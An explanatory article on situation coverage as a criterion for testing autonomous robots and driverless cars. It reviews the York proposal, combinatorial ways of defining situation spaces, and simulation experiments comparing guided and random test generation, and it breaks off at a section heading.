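# Situation coverage as a criterion for testing autonomous robots and vehicles

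## Why code, requirements and scenario tests can miss what a robot will meet

Situation coverage measures how much of the range of situations a robot could meet is exercised by a set of tests. Rob Alexander and Heather Hawkins of the University of York and Drew Rae of Griffith University proposed it for autonomous robots, including driverless cars, in *Situation coverage*. York's computer science department published the paper in February 2015 as technical report YCS-2015-496.

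Coverage criteria come from software testing. Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so testers use a coverage criterion, a rule for what a set of tests must exercise, and score the set by the percentage it covers. The most basic criterion requires every line of source code to be executed by at least one test. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) explains that testers can use a criterion to judge whether their existing tests are adequate and to guide a program that generates new ones. For automated driving systems, testers often also use it to decide when to stop testing, according to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024).

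Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. According to NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification checks that "the product was built right", meaning it matches its design specification. Validation checks that "the right product was built", meaning it does what the people who asked for it expect. A robot can match its specification in every detail and still cause an accident because the specification left something out.

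### Two courier robots

Alexander and colleagues begin with two invented accidents. In one, a delivery robot is driving down a suburban street, keeping to the speed limit and giving way to others, when an ice-cream van comes round the corner. The object on the van's roof looks roughly like a missile or a tank gun. The robot takes emergency evasive action, crosses the opposing lane and the verge, and crashes through a garden fence. It is badly damaged, but nobody is hurt.

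In the other accident, a courier robot is travelling on a fast road in freezing weather and checking for ice. When cars pile up ahead, it steers off the road onto what it identifies as grass, where it should be able to stop before reaching a crowd of children, one of whom is holding a sledge. But the ground is covered in snow, and the robot keeps sliding towards the children with its brakes locked.

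Code coverage (called system coverage in the York paper) means testing until every function, module, branch or path in the software has run at least once. Suppose the courier's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Three tests can exercise every weather branch and score 100% without testing snow, because the software has no snow branch. Code coverage can miss the van case for a similar reason. Any test with a real threat would execute the evasion routine, so a tester who is counting lines of code has no reason to try a harmless object of the same shape.

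Requirements coverage means testing the robot until its conformance with every identified requirement has been adequately checked. If nobody wrote down that the robot must handle snow, there will be no test for snow. Alexander and colleagues class this omission as a failure of validation, while testing against requirements is mostly verification.

A 2018 crash shows the same kind of gap. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted a finding by the NTSB, the US agency that investigated, that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB, the software predicted where a detected object would go from the typical goal of that kind of object and the object's track so far, but it dropped the track whenever it reclassified the object. Uber's engineers had considered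 snow, and they barred testing on roads where it had accumulated. A test plan based on the system's design would have covered that limit but not jaywalkers, who are far more common in Arizona than snow-covered roads.

Scenario coverage means running a representative set of scenarios. Hawkins and Alexander take a scenario to be a linear sequence of stimuli, such as the car in front braking and then a cyclist pulling out. They take a situation to be a starting state of the robot and its surroundings, plus the rules by which that state develops, with no fixed sequence of events. They expect testers to write rather few scenarios and explore each one narrowly, but much of the interesting behaviour begins once the robot has left the expected course. In the snow accident, for example, the courier got into trouble on a route it had picked for itself, whereas a script for a pile-up would probably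 have had it braking in its lane.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit them too. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi then began a manoeuvre meant to improve safety and dragged the pedestrian. Several sensors had registered a person beneath the car, but the software did not recognise what had happened. A scripted collision test could easily have ended at the impact and missed the dragging.

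The objection to scenarios depends on defining them narrowly. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, uses a wider definition, in which a scenario is the development over time between several scenes and parameters may set its course. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* cites a definition of scenario coverage as the extent to which the concrete test scenarios cover the entire space. If testers vary the parameters widely and the other road users react to the robot, such a scenario differs little from a situation. Franco-Vivo measured both kinds of coverage in a simulation of pedestrians crossing in front of a car, and found that the scenario figures added nothing to the situation figures. The York argument therefore holds against fixed scripts but has less force against much of what is now called scenario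 testing.

Manufacturers often cite a cruder measure, the number of miles their vehicles have driven in simulation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this figure has no technical value unless someone explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones and shows that they covered different roads, traffic and weather. It concludes that autonomous vehicles still have no simple and relevant coverage criteria.

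### Why the requirements are hard to write

Developers could try to fill in missing requirements. This is easy enough at the top level, where a rule might say that the robot must not touch a human while moving faster than some speed. Programmers need more concrete rules, such as one that Alexander and colleagues give as an example. If the robot detects a solid object that it may not damage, and is on course to hit it in two seconds, the controller must send a maximum-braking command to each wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of detection. Deriving the concrete rule from the general one requires assumptions about what the robot will meet and what it will be able to recognise.

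Those assumptions can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, because we know what harm looks like but not everything that can lead to it. A skidding car that cannot tell people from mannequins might steer into one pedestrian to avoid knocking over three mannequins. Experience with older systems is a poor guide, since these robots resemble neither human operators nor traditional software, and developers plan to use them for new tasks, such as crawling through rubble to find earthquake survivors. Most of the difficult situations have little to do with the robot's mission and come from what Alexander and colleagues, following Dogramadzi and colleagues, call "getting by" in the world. The robot's surroundings also respond to it. Other drivers, for example, react to what it does, and their reactions change what it must deal with next.

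### Whether a situation space escapes the shared blind spots

A tester who uses situation coverage starts by listing factors in the robot's world, such as terrain, weather, other road users and mission, and the values each can take. All the situations these values can describe make up the situation space. Alexander and colleagues think that drawing up the list may itself reveal forgotten cases, much as writing requirements in a formal notation reveals their ambiguities. Hawkins and Alexander imagine a car whose designers never considered the many interactions possible at a box junction. The car's general driving rules get it through most of the time, but a few rare combinations are dangerous. A criterion that requires tests of a wide range of junction situations may reveal them.

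They also argue, more ambitiously, that situation coverage can help with mistaken assumptions. Testers may misunderstand the world in the same way as the programmers did, and their tests will then miss the errors that this misunderstanding caused. A situation space defines tests very indirectly, so the people who write it have a better chance of not repeating the programmers' errors.

The York paper cites a well-known experiment of the 1980s to illustrate the danger of shared errors. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar echoes call for the launch of an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all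 of them ran on a million more. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program.

The same pattern appears when AI coding agents write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with such agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got 48 usable programs, with 429 coincident failures where about 115 were expected. Changing the agent, the underlying model or the programming language did not remove the overlap in failures.

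Both experiments compare programmers with other programmers, so they support a claim about programmers and testers only by analogy. The errors also differ in kind. The students' shared faults came from gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. More than one of them, for example, tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, whereas in the snow story the specification is at fault. They also suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. If so, whoever draws up the situation space may make mistakes on the same parts as the programmers.

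Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when a second method of finding faults is worth having. Let $\theta_A(i)$ be the probability that method A misses fault $i$, and $\theta_B(i)$ the probability that method B misses it. If the methods work independently on any given fault, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

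$$E(\theta_A\theta_B) = E(\theta_A)\,E(\theta_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Applying one method twice turns the covariance into a variance, which cannot be negative, so repetition brings diminishing returns. With two different methods, the covariance can be negative if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. In a made-up case with two equally common faults, method A misses the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Two rounds of A both miss a random fault with probability 0.41. If method B misses the first fault 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, one round of each lowers that probability to 0.09.

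The blind-spot argument depends on whether situation coverage is good at finding the faults that other testing misses. For example, requirements-based testing is very likely to miss snow if nobody wrote it down. A situation space includes snow if the analyst lists it under terrain, but an analyst who has the same climate and documents in mind as the designers may forget it too. Hawkins and Alexander expect analysts to make different mistakes from developers, but not fewer. Neither York paper measures how different the mistakes are.

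The ice-cream van is harder still, because the analyst would have to think of harmless things that look like weapons. The list of road users that Alexander and colleagues sketch for a simulated car includes parade floats, horses and sheep, but no ice-cream van. A factor that nobody thinks of is missing from both the situation space and the requirements. The coverage percentage does not show the omission, since 100% coverage means 100% of what the analyst listed.

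### Requirements-based testing and safety analysis as rivals

Alexander and colleagues argue that testing for situation coverage differs from even thorough requirements-based testing in where the tests come from and what counts as a failure. They choose situations from knowledge of the outside world rather than from a requirements document, and they judge each run by the top-level safety rules. A run can therefore show that the robot obeyed all its detailed requirements and still hurt someone, which would mean those requirements are wrong. They suspect that this will be the main advantage over requirements-based testing.

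The reply seems sound to methodical testers only if the top-level rules are good. Nobody was hurt in the ice-cream van accident, so the run would pass a rule against striking humans. The tester would also need a rule against, say, swerving across the opposing lane without cause.

Alexander and colleagues find it harder to argue against testing the scenarios that a safety analysis identifies. They call this approach a strong rival because a safety analysis can lead engineers to notice a missing requirement. They respond that the analyses most likely to reveal unforeseen features of the environment are done manually on paper, and do not scale well to complex combinations of events. Some industrial practice is also weak, and its successes may owe more to individual engineers than to the method. An automated search through simulated situations may do better, but they admit that they cannot show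 this because developers are unlikely to share data on which faults each kind of testing missed.

The case for using situation coverage alongside safety analysis is strongest for combinations of factors. An analyst might think of snow, a pile-up and a crowd beside the road but never consider all three together, while a computer can work through many such combinations. Safety analysis seems well suited to supplying the individual factors. Hawkins and Alexander propose building situation spaces from the list of environmental factors that Dogramadzi and colleagues drew up for their hazard analysis.

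Alexander and colleagues at York offer situation coverage as a complement to other methods. They consider it unwise to rely on any single criterion or to generate tests from coverage criteria alone. On the second point they cite *Moving the Goalposts*, in which Gay, Staats and colleagues compared ways of reaching code coverage. Random tests, reduced to a subset that kept the same coverage, found up to 135% more faults than tests that a tool had generated to achieve it. The tools tended to take the shortest path to each item and leave the other inputs at their default values. Alexander and colleagues see the same risk for robots, where easy tests could each cover one item and challenge the robot very little. They think situation coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests produced in another way. They left for later work the question of whether it adds anything to a mature process that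 already has code and requirements coverage.

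## How to define situations and combine them into a measure

Testers define a situation space by listing the factors and dividing each into a few values. Each combination of values is a cell in that space. To calculate a coverage percentage, testers must also choose a rule for combining the values and decide when a test has covered a cell. Each of these steps leaves out some detail of the world, and a fault may depend on a missing detail.

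### Factors and values

Arnold and Alexander outlined the measure in *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation* (2013), two years before the full proposal. They described a situation as a map, the other robots or vehicles on it, and a mission. For example, a vehicle might deliver a package along an empty motorway, drive through a stationary traffic jam under time pressure, or steer between abandoned cars and spilt fuel. Alexander and colleagues add the weather and the robot's own condition, such as a sticky wheel or patchy contact with its supervisor.

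*Situation hyperspace* (University of York, 2020), a blog post about a self-driving car project, describes designing the situation space as one of the hardest parts of the work. The project team looked for factors in existing catalogues of driving conditions, including one from the US road safety agency. They could not simply copy these catalogues, because a test generator needs a structure it can search for valid situations.

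In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) give a small example of a simulated drone surveying a mine. Their model of the drone's operating conditions includes airflow, dust, methane, machinery, crew and wall materials, and allows thousands of combinations. From this model they took five factors with two values each: whether the mission involves turning a corner, whether an obstacle is in the way, whether any waypoint is near a wall, whether the mine is lit or totally dark, and whether a person is present. That makes $2^5 = 32$ cells. They acknowledge that the full space is limitless and that defining a situation space means choosing where to look first.

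Their grid has no factor for the drone's own condition, such as a weak battery, and no cell for dim light. In one test in total darkness, the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar, but a tester who filled all 32 cells would still not know how much light the drone needs. The same problem arises whenever a continuous factor is divided into levels, and the dividing points are often chosen for convenience. Hawkins and Alexander divided three distances into six levels each, which gave 216 cells, and they call the number of levels arbitrary.

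### The junction example

Alexander and colleagues use a simulated driverless car to show how to combine factors. They imagine a simulator that can lay roads at any angle and vary their width, surface, camber and markings, so the number of possible road systems is practically infinite. They reduce each map to junctions joined by roads, and allow roads to leave a junction only to the north, east, south or west. A road at any other angle is rounded to the nearest of these directions, and two roads that round to the same direction count as one. They admit that this simplification could delete some routes and change the traffic.

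Each of the four roads is either present or absent, which gives $2^4 = 16$ arrangements. Leaving out the one with no roads gives 15 junction shapes: four dead ends, six shapes with two roads, four T-junctions and a crossroads.

The second factor is the other road user. The imagined simulator offers many types, including drunk pedestrians, learner drivers and over-wide lorries carrying small houses. Alexander and colleagues use only a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian, all behaving as competent adults would.

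The simplest way to combine the two factors is to require the robot to meet each junction shape and each kind of road user at least once. That makes $15 + 4 = 19$ cells. The number grows slowly as testers add detail, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that the rule is much use. A robot could score 100% without ever meeting a lorry at a T-junction. They prefer to require every kind of road user at every shape, which makes $15 \times 4 = 60$ cells.

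Alexander and colleagues say that real use would need at least eight directions, and possibly 16 to capture sharp hairpins on country lanes. Extending the York paper's arithmetic to eight directions gives $2^8 - 1 = 255$ shapes and $255 \times 4 = 1{,}020$ pairings. Sixteen directions give 65,535 shapes and 262,140 pairings.

Adding behaviour as a third factor multiplies the number of cells again. The paper suggests three behaviour profiles: an expert driver, a driver below test standard and a drunk driver. If testers interpret these loosely enough to fit pedestrians, then with four directions there are $15 \times 4 \times 3 = 180$ combinations of all three factors.

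*Combination Testing Strategies* (Grindal, Offutt and Andler, 2004) describes a compromise used in software testing called pair-wise coverage. It requires every pair of values from any two factors to appear in at least one test, but not every triple. One way to achieve this is with a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. If the rows, columns and symbols represent three factors with three values each, the grid's nine cells give nine tests that cover every pair, whereas testing every combination would take 27.

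The same idea works for the junctions. A tester can draw a table with 15 rows for the shapes and four columns for the road users, then write one of the three profiles in each cell so that every row and every column contains all three. Each cell is one test, and the 60 tests cover every pair of values. A smaller set could not, because there are 60 pairs of shape and road user alone. The table below assumes that the robot meets one road user at one junction in each run.

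| Rule for 15 shapes, 4 road users and 3 profiles | Items to tick | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each value once | 22 | 15 |
| Every pair of values | 117 | 60 |
| Every full combination | 180 | 180 |

Adding three kinds of weather would raise the total number of combinations to 540, but 60 well-chosen runs could still cover every pair of values. Covering every pair can still miss faults that appear only when three or more values coincide. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report software faults that took three to six interacting factors to trigger, though they had not yet seen one that took seven.

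The rule for combining factors can matter more than the choice of factors. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) uses eight environmental factors with six values each and 12 situations at a T-junction. It counts each value and each situation separately, which gives 60 items to cover. Counting every combination would give about 20 million. Readers of a coverage percentage therefore need to know which rule the testers used.

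### When 100% is out of reach

A useful criterion has to be tractable, and Alexander and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word. In the first, a criterion is tractable if testers can calculate what percentage a set of tests has covered. They can't calculate the percentage of all faults found, because nobody knows how many faults there are, or the percentage of all paths covered in a program with loops, because there are infinitely many.

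In the second sense, testers can reach 100% under realistic conditions. A criterion that requires all possible maps does not meet this standard, even if roads run in only four directions and the size of the map is limited. Suppose the junctions sit on a five-by-five grid, with a possible road between each pair of neighbours. Each of the 40 possible roads is either present or absent, so there are $2^{40}$ maps, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at one map per second would take about 35,000 years. Requiring the 15 junction shapes instead avoids this problem, because a handful of maps can contain all of them.

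Testers can also drop combinations they consider too improbable, for example those with an estimated probability below one in a million. Alexander and colleagues warn that such estimates will always be at least slightly wrong, so a target of $10^{-6}$ might call for a cut-off of $10^{-8}$.

A coverage measure may be useful for comparison even if nobody can reach 100%. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues point out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the pairs, triples and larger combinations, so testers can measure that proportion. But Alexander and colleagues say it is quite unclear how much confidence a figure below 100% justifies.

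### What is on the map and what happens there

Testers still have to decide when a cell counts as covered. Alexander and colleagues distinguish a macro view from a micro view. In the macro view, the tester looks at the situation as a whole, so if there are trees on the map, the tests have covered trees. The tester can also count traffic density, such as a steady 15 other cars in a village, and mission type. In the micro view, the tester watches the run and notes small-scale interactions, such as following a vehicle at a fixed distance, overtaking, or meeting a car head-on in the wrong lane.

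A second choice is whether to score a test from its initial set-up, called ahead-of-run coverage, or from what happened during the run, called in-run coverage. Macro factors mostly suit ahead-of-run coverage and micro factors mostly suit in-run coverage, but testers can sometimes predict an interaction from the set-up. For example, if a stationary car blocks the lane on the robot's natural route, the robot will very probably overtake it.

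Scoring a map before the run takes little computation and is easy to automate. A program can check the map against the cells and discard it without simulating it, which is how Hawkins and Alexander used their 216 cells. But in the junction example, this score shows little about what the robot encounters. A map with a T-junction and a lorry anywhere on it ticks the cell for that pair, even if the robot never sees either. One large map with all 15 shapes and all four kinds of road user would tick all 60 cells before the run started.

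With in-run scoring, a cell stays empty until the robot has met that road user at a junction of that shape. Alexander and colleagues suggest counting a meeting only if the robot had to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course. They consider in-run scoring the more powerful approach in general, but it is also more work. Somebody has to write a detector for such meetings, which they expect could be difficult, and the tester cannot be sure beforehand which cells a run will fill. The score also depends on the robot, so the same tests may fill different cells if a software update changes which routes it prefers.

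Later work has mostly taken the easier option. Tahir and Alexander define a situation as the configuration before the simulation starts, and Franco-Vivo adopts a similar definition. Proma and colleagues mark a cell as covered before they fly the drone. If the drone hits a wall in the dark on its way to an obstacle, their method still counts the obstacle as covered.

Ordinary software has a similar problem when one invalid input stops a program before it has processed the others. Grindal and colleagues describe the usual remedy of putting only one invalid value in each test. Robot testers can only partly follow this advice, because they want to know what happens when several difficulties coincide. In-run scoring suits them better, since it would not count the obstacle cell as covered until a drone reached the obstacle.

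### What a cell assumes

A tester who runs one test per cell and moves on is relying on the uniformity hypothesis. This is the assumption that the robot fails in all the situations in a cell or in none of them. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, gave a formal version for conventional programs. Adapted to a cell $C$, with $P(s)$ meaning that the robot behaves safely in situation $s$, it reads

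$$P(s_0) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall s \in C,\; P(s) \qquad \text{for any } s_0 \in C.$$

The hypothesis is that one safe run in a cell shows that the whole cell is safe. Bernot and colleagues concede that it is strong, but argue that it only makes explicit what testers often assume.

Alexander and colleagues give two examples of faults that would break it. In the first, the robot's software ignores how long vehicles are and how widely they turn. A lorry comes from the north and turns left while the robot comes from the east and turns right. The robot times its turn to match the lorry's, but the lorry takes longer to clear the junction and its back wheels swing out. In the second, the software treats all vehicles as having the same speed and acceleration. A bicycle is crossing from south to east, and the robot starts its turn from east to north too early because it predicts that the bicycle will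 be gone.

The criterion requires a lorry and a bicycle at every junction shape, but it does not specify the directions in which anyone enters or leaves. A tester could therefore cover all 60 cells and miss both faults. At a crossroads, the robot has four ways in and three ways out, and a lorry that enters by a different road has three ways in and three ways out, giving 108 combinations within a single cell. The dangerous pair of turns accounts for only four of them, one for each way of rotating the junction. Even in those four, the approach speeds and timing have to be right. Alexander and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the criterion forces testers to run cases with some of the properties needed to reveal the faults.

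Making the directions a factor would help, but another factor may always be missing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe the general problem with dividing a program's inputs into classes. If the program succeeds on some inputs in a class and fails on others, one test from that class shows little. If testers could show that no class was mixed in this way, one successful test from each would prove the program correct, but in general they cannot expect to find such a division. Hamlet and Taylor write that the method "can be no better than the information that defines its subdomains". Robots that make random choices add a further complication. In Hawkins and Alexander's simulator, the car chose its turns partly by chance, so even repeated runs on the same map could end differently.

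For these reasons, Alexander and colleagues say that a situation coverage criterion needs a theory behind it, meaning some reason to believe that its cells are at least close to uniform. They propose three possible grounds:

- **Past experience** of which things and combinations have caused trouble for similar systems.
- **An abstract model of a robot**, such as NASA's Goddard Agent Architecture, which would let testers treat situations as equivalent if they mean the same thing to the model.
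- **Stepwise refinement of the environment**, starting from a very abstract description and adding detail systematically.

Past experience is the easiest to obtain, but Alexander and colleagues argue that experience with existing systems transfers poorly to autonomous robots. Refining the environment would show where each factor came from, but not whether the software treats two situations alike. An abstract model looks more promising for the lorry fault. If the model had a part that predicts when another vehicle will clear the junction, a tester would have a reason to vary that vehicle's length and path. This works only to the extent that the real software resembles the model.

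None of the later York studies builds such a theory. Hawkins and Alexander chose their three distances mostly because they were easy to understand and program. Tahir and Alexander came closest to the first ground when they chose T-junctions because of their high accident rate, but the accidents involved human drivers. A tester can use the accident rate to choose where to test, but not to decide how finely to divide the situations there.

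### Tests that tick cells without testing much

Alexander and colleagues think that situation coverage is especially likely to allow undemanding tests because a situation has no natural end. A scenario test ends when its script finishes, and a requirements test ends once it has triggered the requirement and left time to observe the result. It is much less obvious when a robot has spent long enough near a lorry at a junction.

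One remedy is to score coverage during the run, which ensures that certain interactions happen. If a meeting counts only when the robot has to react, a lorry parked far from the junction no longer covers the cell. But a lorry can still cover the cell if it turns in a direction that doesn't reveal the fault.

Alexander and colleagues suggest addressing that problem by testing each cell several times, perhaps ten, with runs that differ at random. Hamlet and Taylor likewise advise sampling imperfect classes repeatedly. A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, indicates how much this could help with the lorry. The dangerous pair of turns makes up 4 of the 108 combinations at a crossroads and 2 of 24 at each of the four T-junctions. If all combinations are equally likely, one lorry test at each of these five shapes has a 32% chance of including the pair at least once, and ten at each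 have a 98% chance. If the timing is also right in only one in ten of the runs that include the pair, the chances fall to 4% and 31%. Repetition therefore works well when the tester has overlooked a factor with few values, but much less well when the fault appears only if several things coincide. Ten repetitions also increase the full set from 60 runs to 600.

The other remedy is to first make sure each test is worthwhile by another standard, such as its expected difficulty or the requirements it exercises, and then check which cells the whole set leaves empty.

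## How to generate the tests, and whether they beat random ones

A coverage criterion finds no faults by itself, so testers also need a way to generate situations that satisfy it. Ideally, Alexander and colleagues would use a program that can build a situation for any given cell. Such a program can be hard to write, especially if the cells describe interactions during a run, because describing a situation is easier than coding a way to produce it. If it is too hard, they suggest a heuristic search such as an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best candidates until one meets the goal. The baseline for comparison is random generation, which produces situations without regard to which cells are already covered.

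### The case for guided generation

Any random generator favours some situations over others. Alexander and colleagues argue that some situations will arise only from an unlikely combination of random choices. The problem gets worse as the generator becomes more complex, and a generator of plausible situations is bound to be complex. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes, for example, that many testing methods pick routes on a map at random, and that a car following such routes is unlikely to meet enough roundabouts.

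A generator tuned to real traffic would miss situations thought to be very rare. Alexander and colleagues argue that some of these will be more common than estimated, since the probabilities are uncertain. Testers also can't run as many detailed simulations as they would like, so they may lack the data for the statistical claims they want to make. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites an estimate that demonstrating a vehicle's safety at conventional levels of statistical confidence would take over 11 billion miles of driving.

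Testers could instead search for difficult situations, such as those with many junctions between start and destination. But people don't always know what will be difficult for a robot. Alexander and colleagues point out that anyone who did would already know roughly where the bugs are.

These arguments show that random generation leaves gaps, but not that the gaps contain faults or that search is the most efficient way to fill them. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of covering a two-dimensional space of test features. Hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, covered the most and was the most efficient, but random sampling could be "surprisingly effective".

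Alexander and colleagues describe two levels of success for a coverage criterion. At the lower level, it helps testers find bugs that they might have found in other ways with about the same effort. At the higher level, it helps them find bugs that they would probably have missed. A criterion that doesn't reach even the lower level is worse than none. To find out which level a criterion reaches, Alexander and colleagues suggest deliberately adding faults to the software and checking whether tests guided by the criterion reveal them.

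### Hawkins and Alexander's simulated car (2019)

Hawkins and Alexander made this comparison in a small simulator. A car drives around a network of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends until it finds a target. It must not hit parked or moving cars, leave the road, or cross the centre line without good reason. They seeded the driving software, which was simple, research-grade code, with 20 faults and used the seven that were easiest to trigger, such as halving the range at which the car sees road markings.

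Hawkins and Alexander defined their 216 cells by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Building a map for a chosen cell would have been very difficult, so their program made maps at random and ran a map only if its cell was still empty. It checked 20,000 maps and ran each accepted map seven times, once per fault. They repeated the process five times. They gave the random generator the same computing time, and it ran every map it made.

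Guided generation covered about 80% of the cells, compared with 36% for random generation. The random generator ran 218 maps on average but filled only about 78 cells. If each map had been equally likely to land in any cell, 218 maps would have filled about 137. This supports the claim that random generators are biased. The same bias limited the guided method, which could only choose among maps that the random generator produced. After 20,000 candidates, about 46 cells were still empty because maps that fit them were either very rare or impossible.

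The extra coverage made little difference to fault-finding. Both methods found all seven faults. Guided maps revealed an average of 5.05 faults each, and random maps 4.50. All seven faults showed up in 27% of guided maps and 20% of random maps. But the random generator ran more maps in the same time, so it made more detections in total, roughly 980 compared with 860 for the guided one.

More than half of the advantage per map came from two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. The detection rate for each was 16 percentage points higher in guided runs than in random runs, compared with 3 to 6 points higher for the other faults. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because guided maps tended to put the target further from the start, which gave the car more chances to overtake. If so, the gain came from longer drives, and a random generator set to produce larger maps might have matched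 it.

Hawkins and Alexander also produced sets of maps with coverage between 38% and 68%. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in the share of runs that found a fault ($r^2 = 0.17$). This is discouraging, but the share of runs isn't quite the right measure, because a tester needs at least one run to expose each fault. A varied set could achieve that even if most of its runs found nothing.

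The software's own defects made all these figures harder to interpret. About a third of runs had an accident even with no seeded fault. The system counted a fault as found if the faulty code ran and an accident happened in the same run, even if the fault didn't cause the accident. With accidents in a third of runs, a harmless fault would have a 98% chance of being "found" within ten runs that triggered it. It therefore means little that both methods found all seven faults.

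### The SitCov framework (2021)

SitCov, a framework that Tahir and Alexander presented in 2021 and published in 2022, uses a more realistic, open-source simulator called CARLA. In each run, the car under test meets one other vehicle at a T-junction. The 12 possible encounters differ in where the two vehicles come from and where they are going. There are also eight environmental factors, including fog density, rain and road friction, and each has six levels, called bins.

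Tahir and Alexander wanted to test a manufacturer's driving software but could not easily get any, so they built a simple system from a single camera, a ready-made neural network that detects vehicles, and route-planning and control code from CARLA's examples. The car brakes when the network detects another vehicle close enough to the car and to the centre of the image.

SitCov chooses a bin for each factor at random but gives more weight to bins it has used less. It passes the counts $n_i$ through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities

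$$p_i = \frac{e^{n_i}}{\sum_j e^{n_j}}.$$

The most-used bin has the highest probability at this stage, so SitCov then inverts the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Tahir and Alexander do not specify in the paper whether "inverted" means $1/p_i$ or $1-p_i$, and the choice affects which bins SitCov favours. Suppose SitCov has used three bins 10, 5 and 0 times. With $1/p_i$, the unused bin has a 99% chance of being chosen next. With $1-p_i$, it has a 50% chance and the bin used five times has almost the same chance, so the rule does little more than avoid the most-used bin.

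Each method generated 100 situations, which were simulated first without seeded faults and then with each of three faults. One fault made the car ignore a vehicle unless the network's confidence was at least 95%. Another made it ignore vehicles away from the centre of the image, and the third delayed braking until the other vehicle was extremely close.

| Failures per 100 runs | Random | Guided |
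|---|---|---|
| No seeded fault | 30 | 30 |
| Confidence threshold too high | 69 | 58 |
| Field of attention too narrow | 54 | 51 |
| Braking distance too short | 40 | 37 |

Random generation produced more failures with every fault, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the runs were independent, even the gap of 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The three comparisons also reuse the same situations, so they are not three separate results.

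Tahir and Alexander conclude that the methods are about equally good at revealing faults, but that evenly spread tests give more trustworthy failure rates. Some encounters in the random set had a failure rate of 100%, which can easily happen when an encounter is tested only once or twice. They warn that random generation could test one encounter once and the other 11 a total of 99 times. If all 12 encounters are equally likely, however, there is only about a 2% chance that 100 random runs will test any of them fewer than twice.

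An even spread helps, but the failure rates are still rough. With about eight runs per encounter, two failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. Rates for single weather factors are somewhat more precise, with about 17 runs per bin. Tahir and Alexander could see that failures became more common with more water on the road, which made the camera images noisier, while friction had little effect. But 100 runs are too few to estimate rates for combinations of factors, because they can cover at most 100 of about 20 million cells. Even the failure rate for one encounter at one level of fog would be based on one or two runs.

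On a University of York blog in 2020, Tahir described an early plan to search more heavily around situations that made the car fail. The published framework left this for future work.

### Subtler faults (2023)

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that Tahir's faults were too easy to find, because any set of tests will reveal a fault that causes crashes in almost every situation. They expected guided generation to do better with subtler faults, so they repeated the experiment with the same simple car and weaker versions of the three faults. For example, they raised the confidence threshold from its normal 0.70 to 0.80 instead of Tahir's 0.95, and shortened the braking distance from 2.5 metres to 1.5 metres instead of Tahir's 1 metre.

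Random generation still did better overall, although the two methods were about equal on the field-of-attention fault. With the braking fault, guided generation produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. This is odd because the fault makes the car brake later, which is unlikely to have made it safer. Proma and Alexander suggest that the result may come from the car's simple algorithm and single camera.

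Chance could also explain it. If the 27 failures came from 100 runs, as in the earlier study, and the underlying failure rate was 30%, the count would typically vary by four or five between sets. Proma and Alexander's runs without seeded faults show how much results can vary. In two of the three sets the methods had about the same number of failures, but in the other random generation had many more.

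CARLA's results can also vary between identical runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured deviations of up to 59 cm in the paths of cars and pedestrians when the same simulation ran repeatedly. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change without any change to the test. Tahir and Alexander count a fault's effects by subtracting the failures without it from the failures with it in the same situations. This variation can distort their count, because a near miss can become a crash on the second run for reasons unrelated to the fault. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) concludes that testers can study the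 effect of a CARLA set-up only statistically, over multiple runs.

### Why counting failures is a poor test

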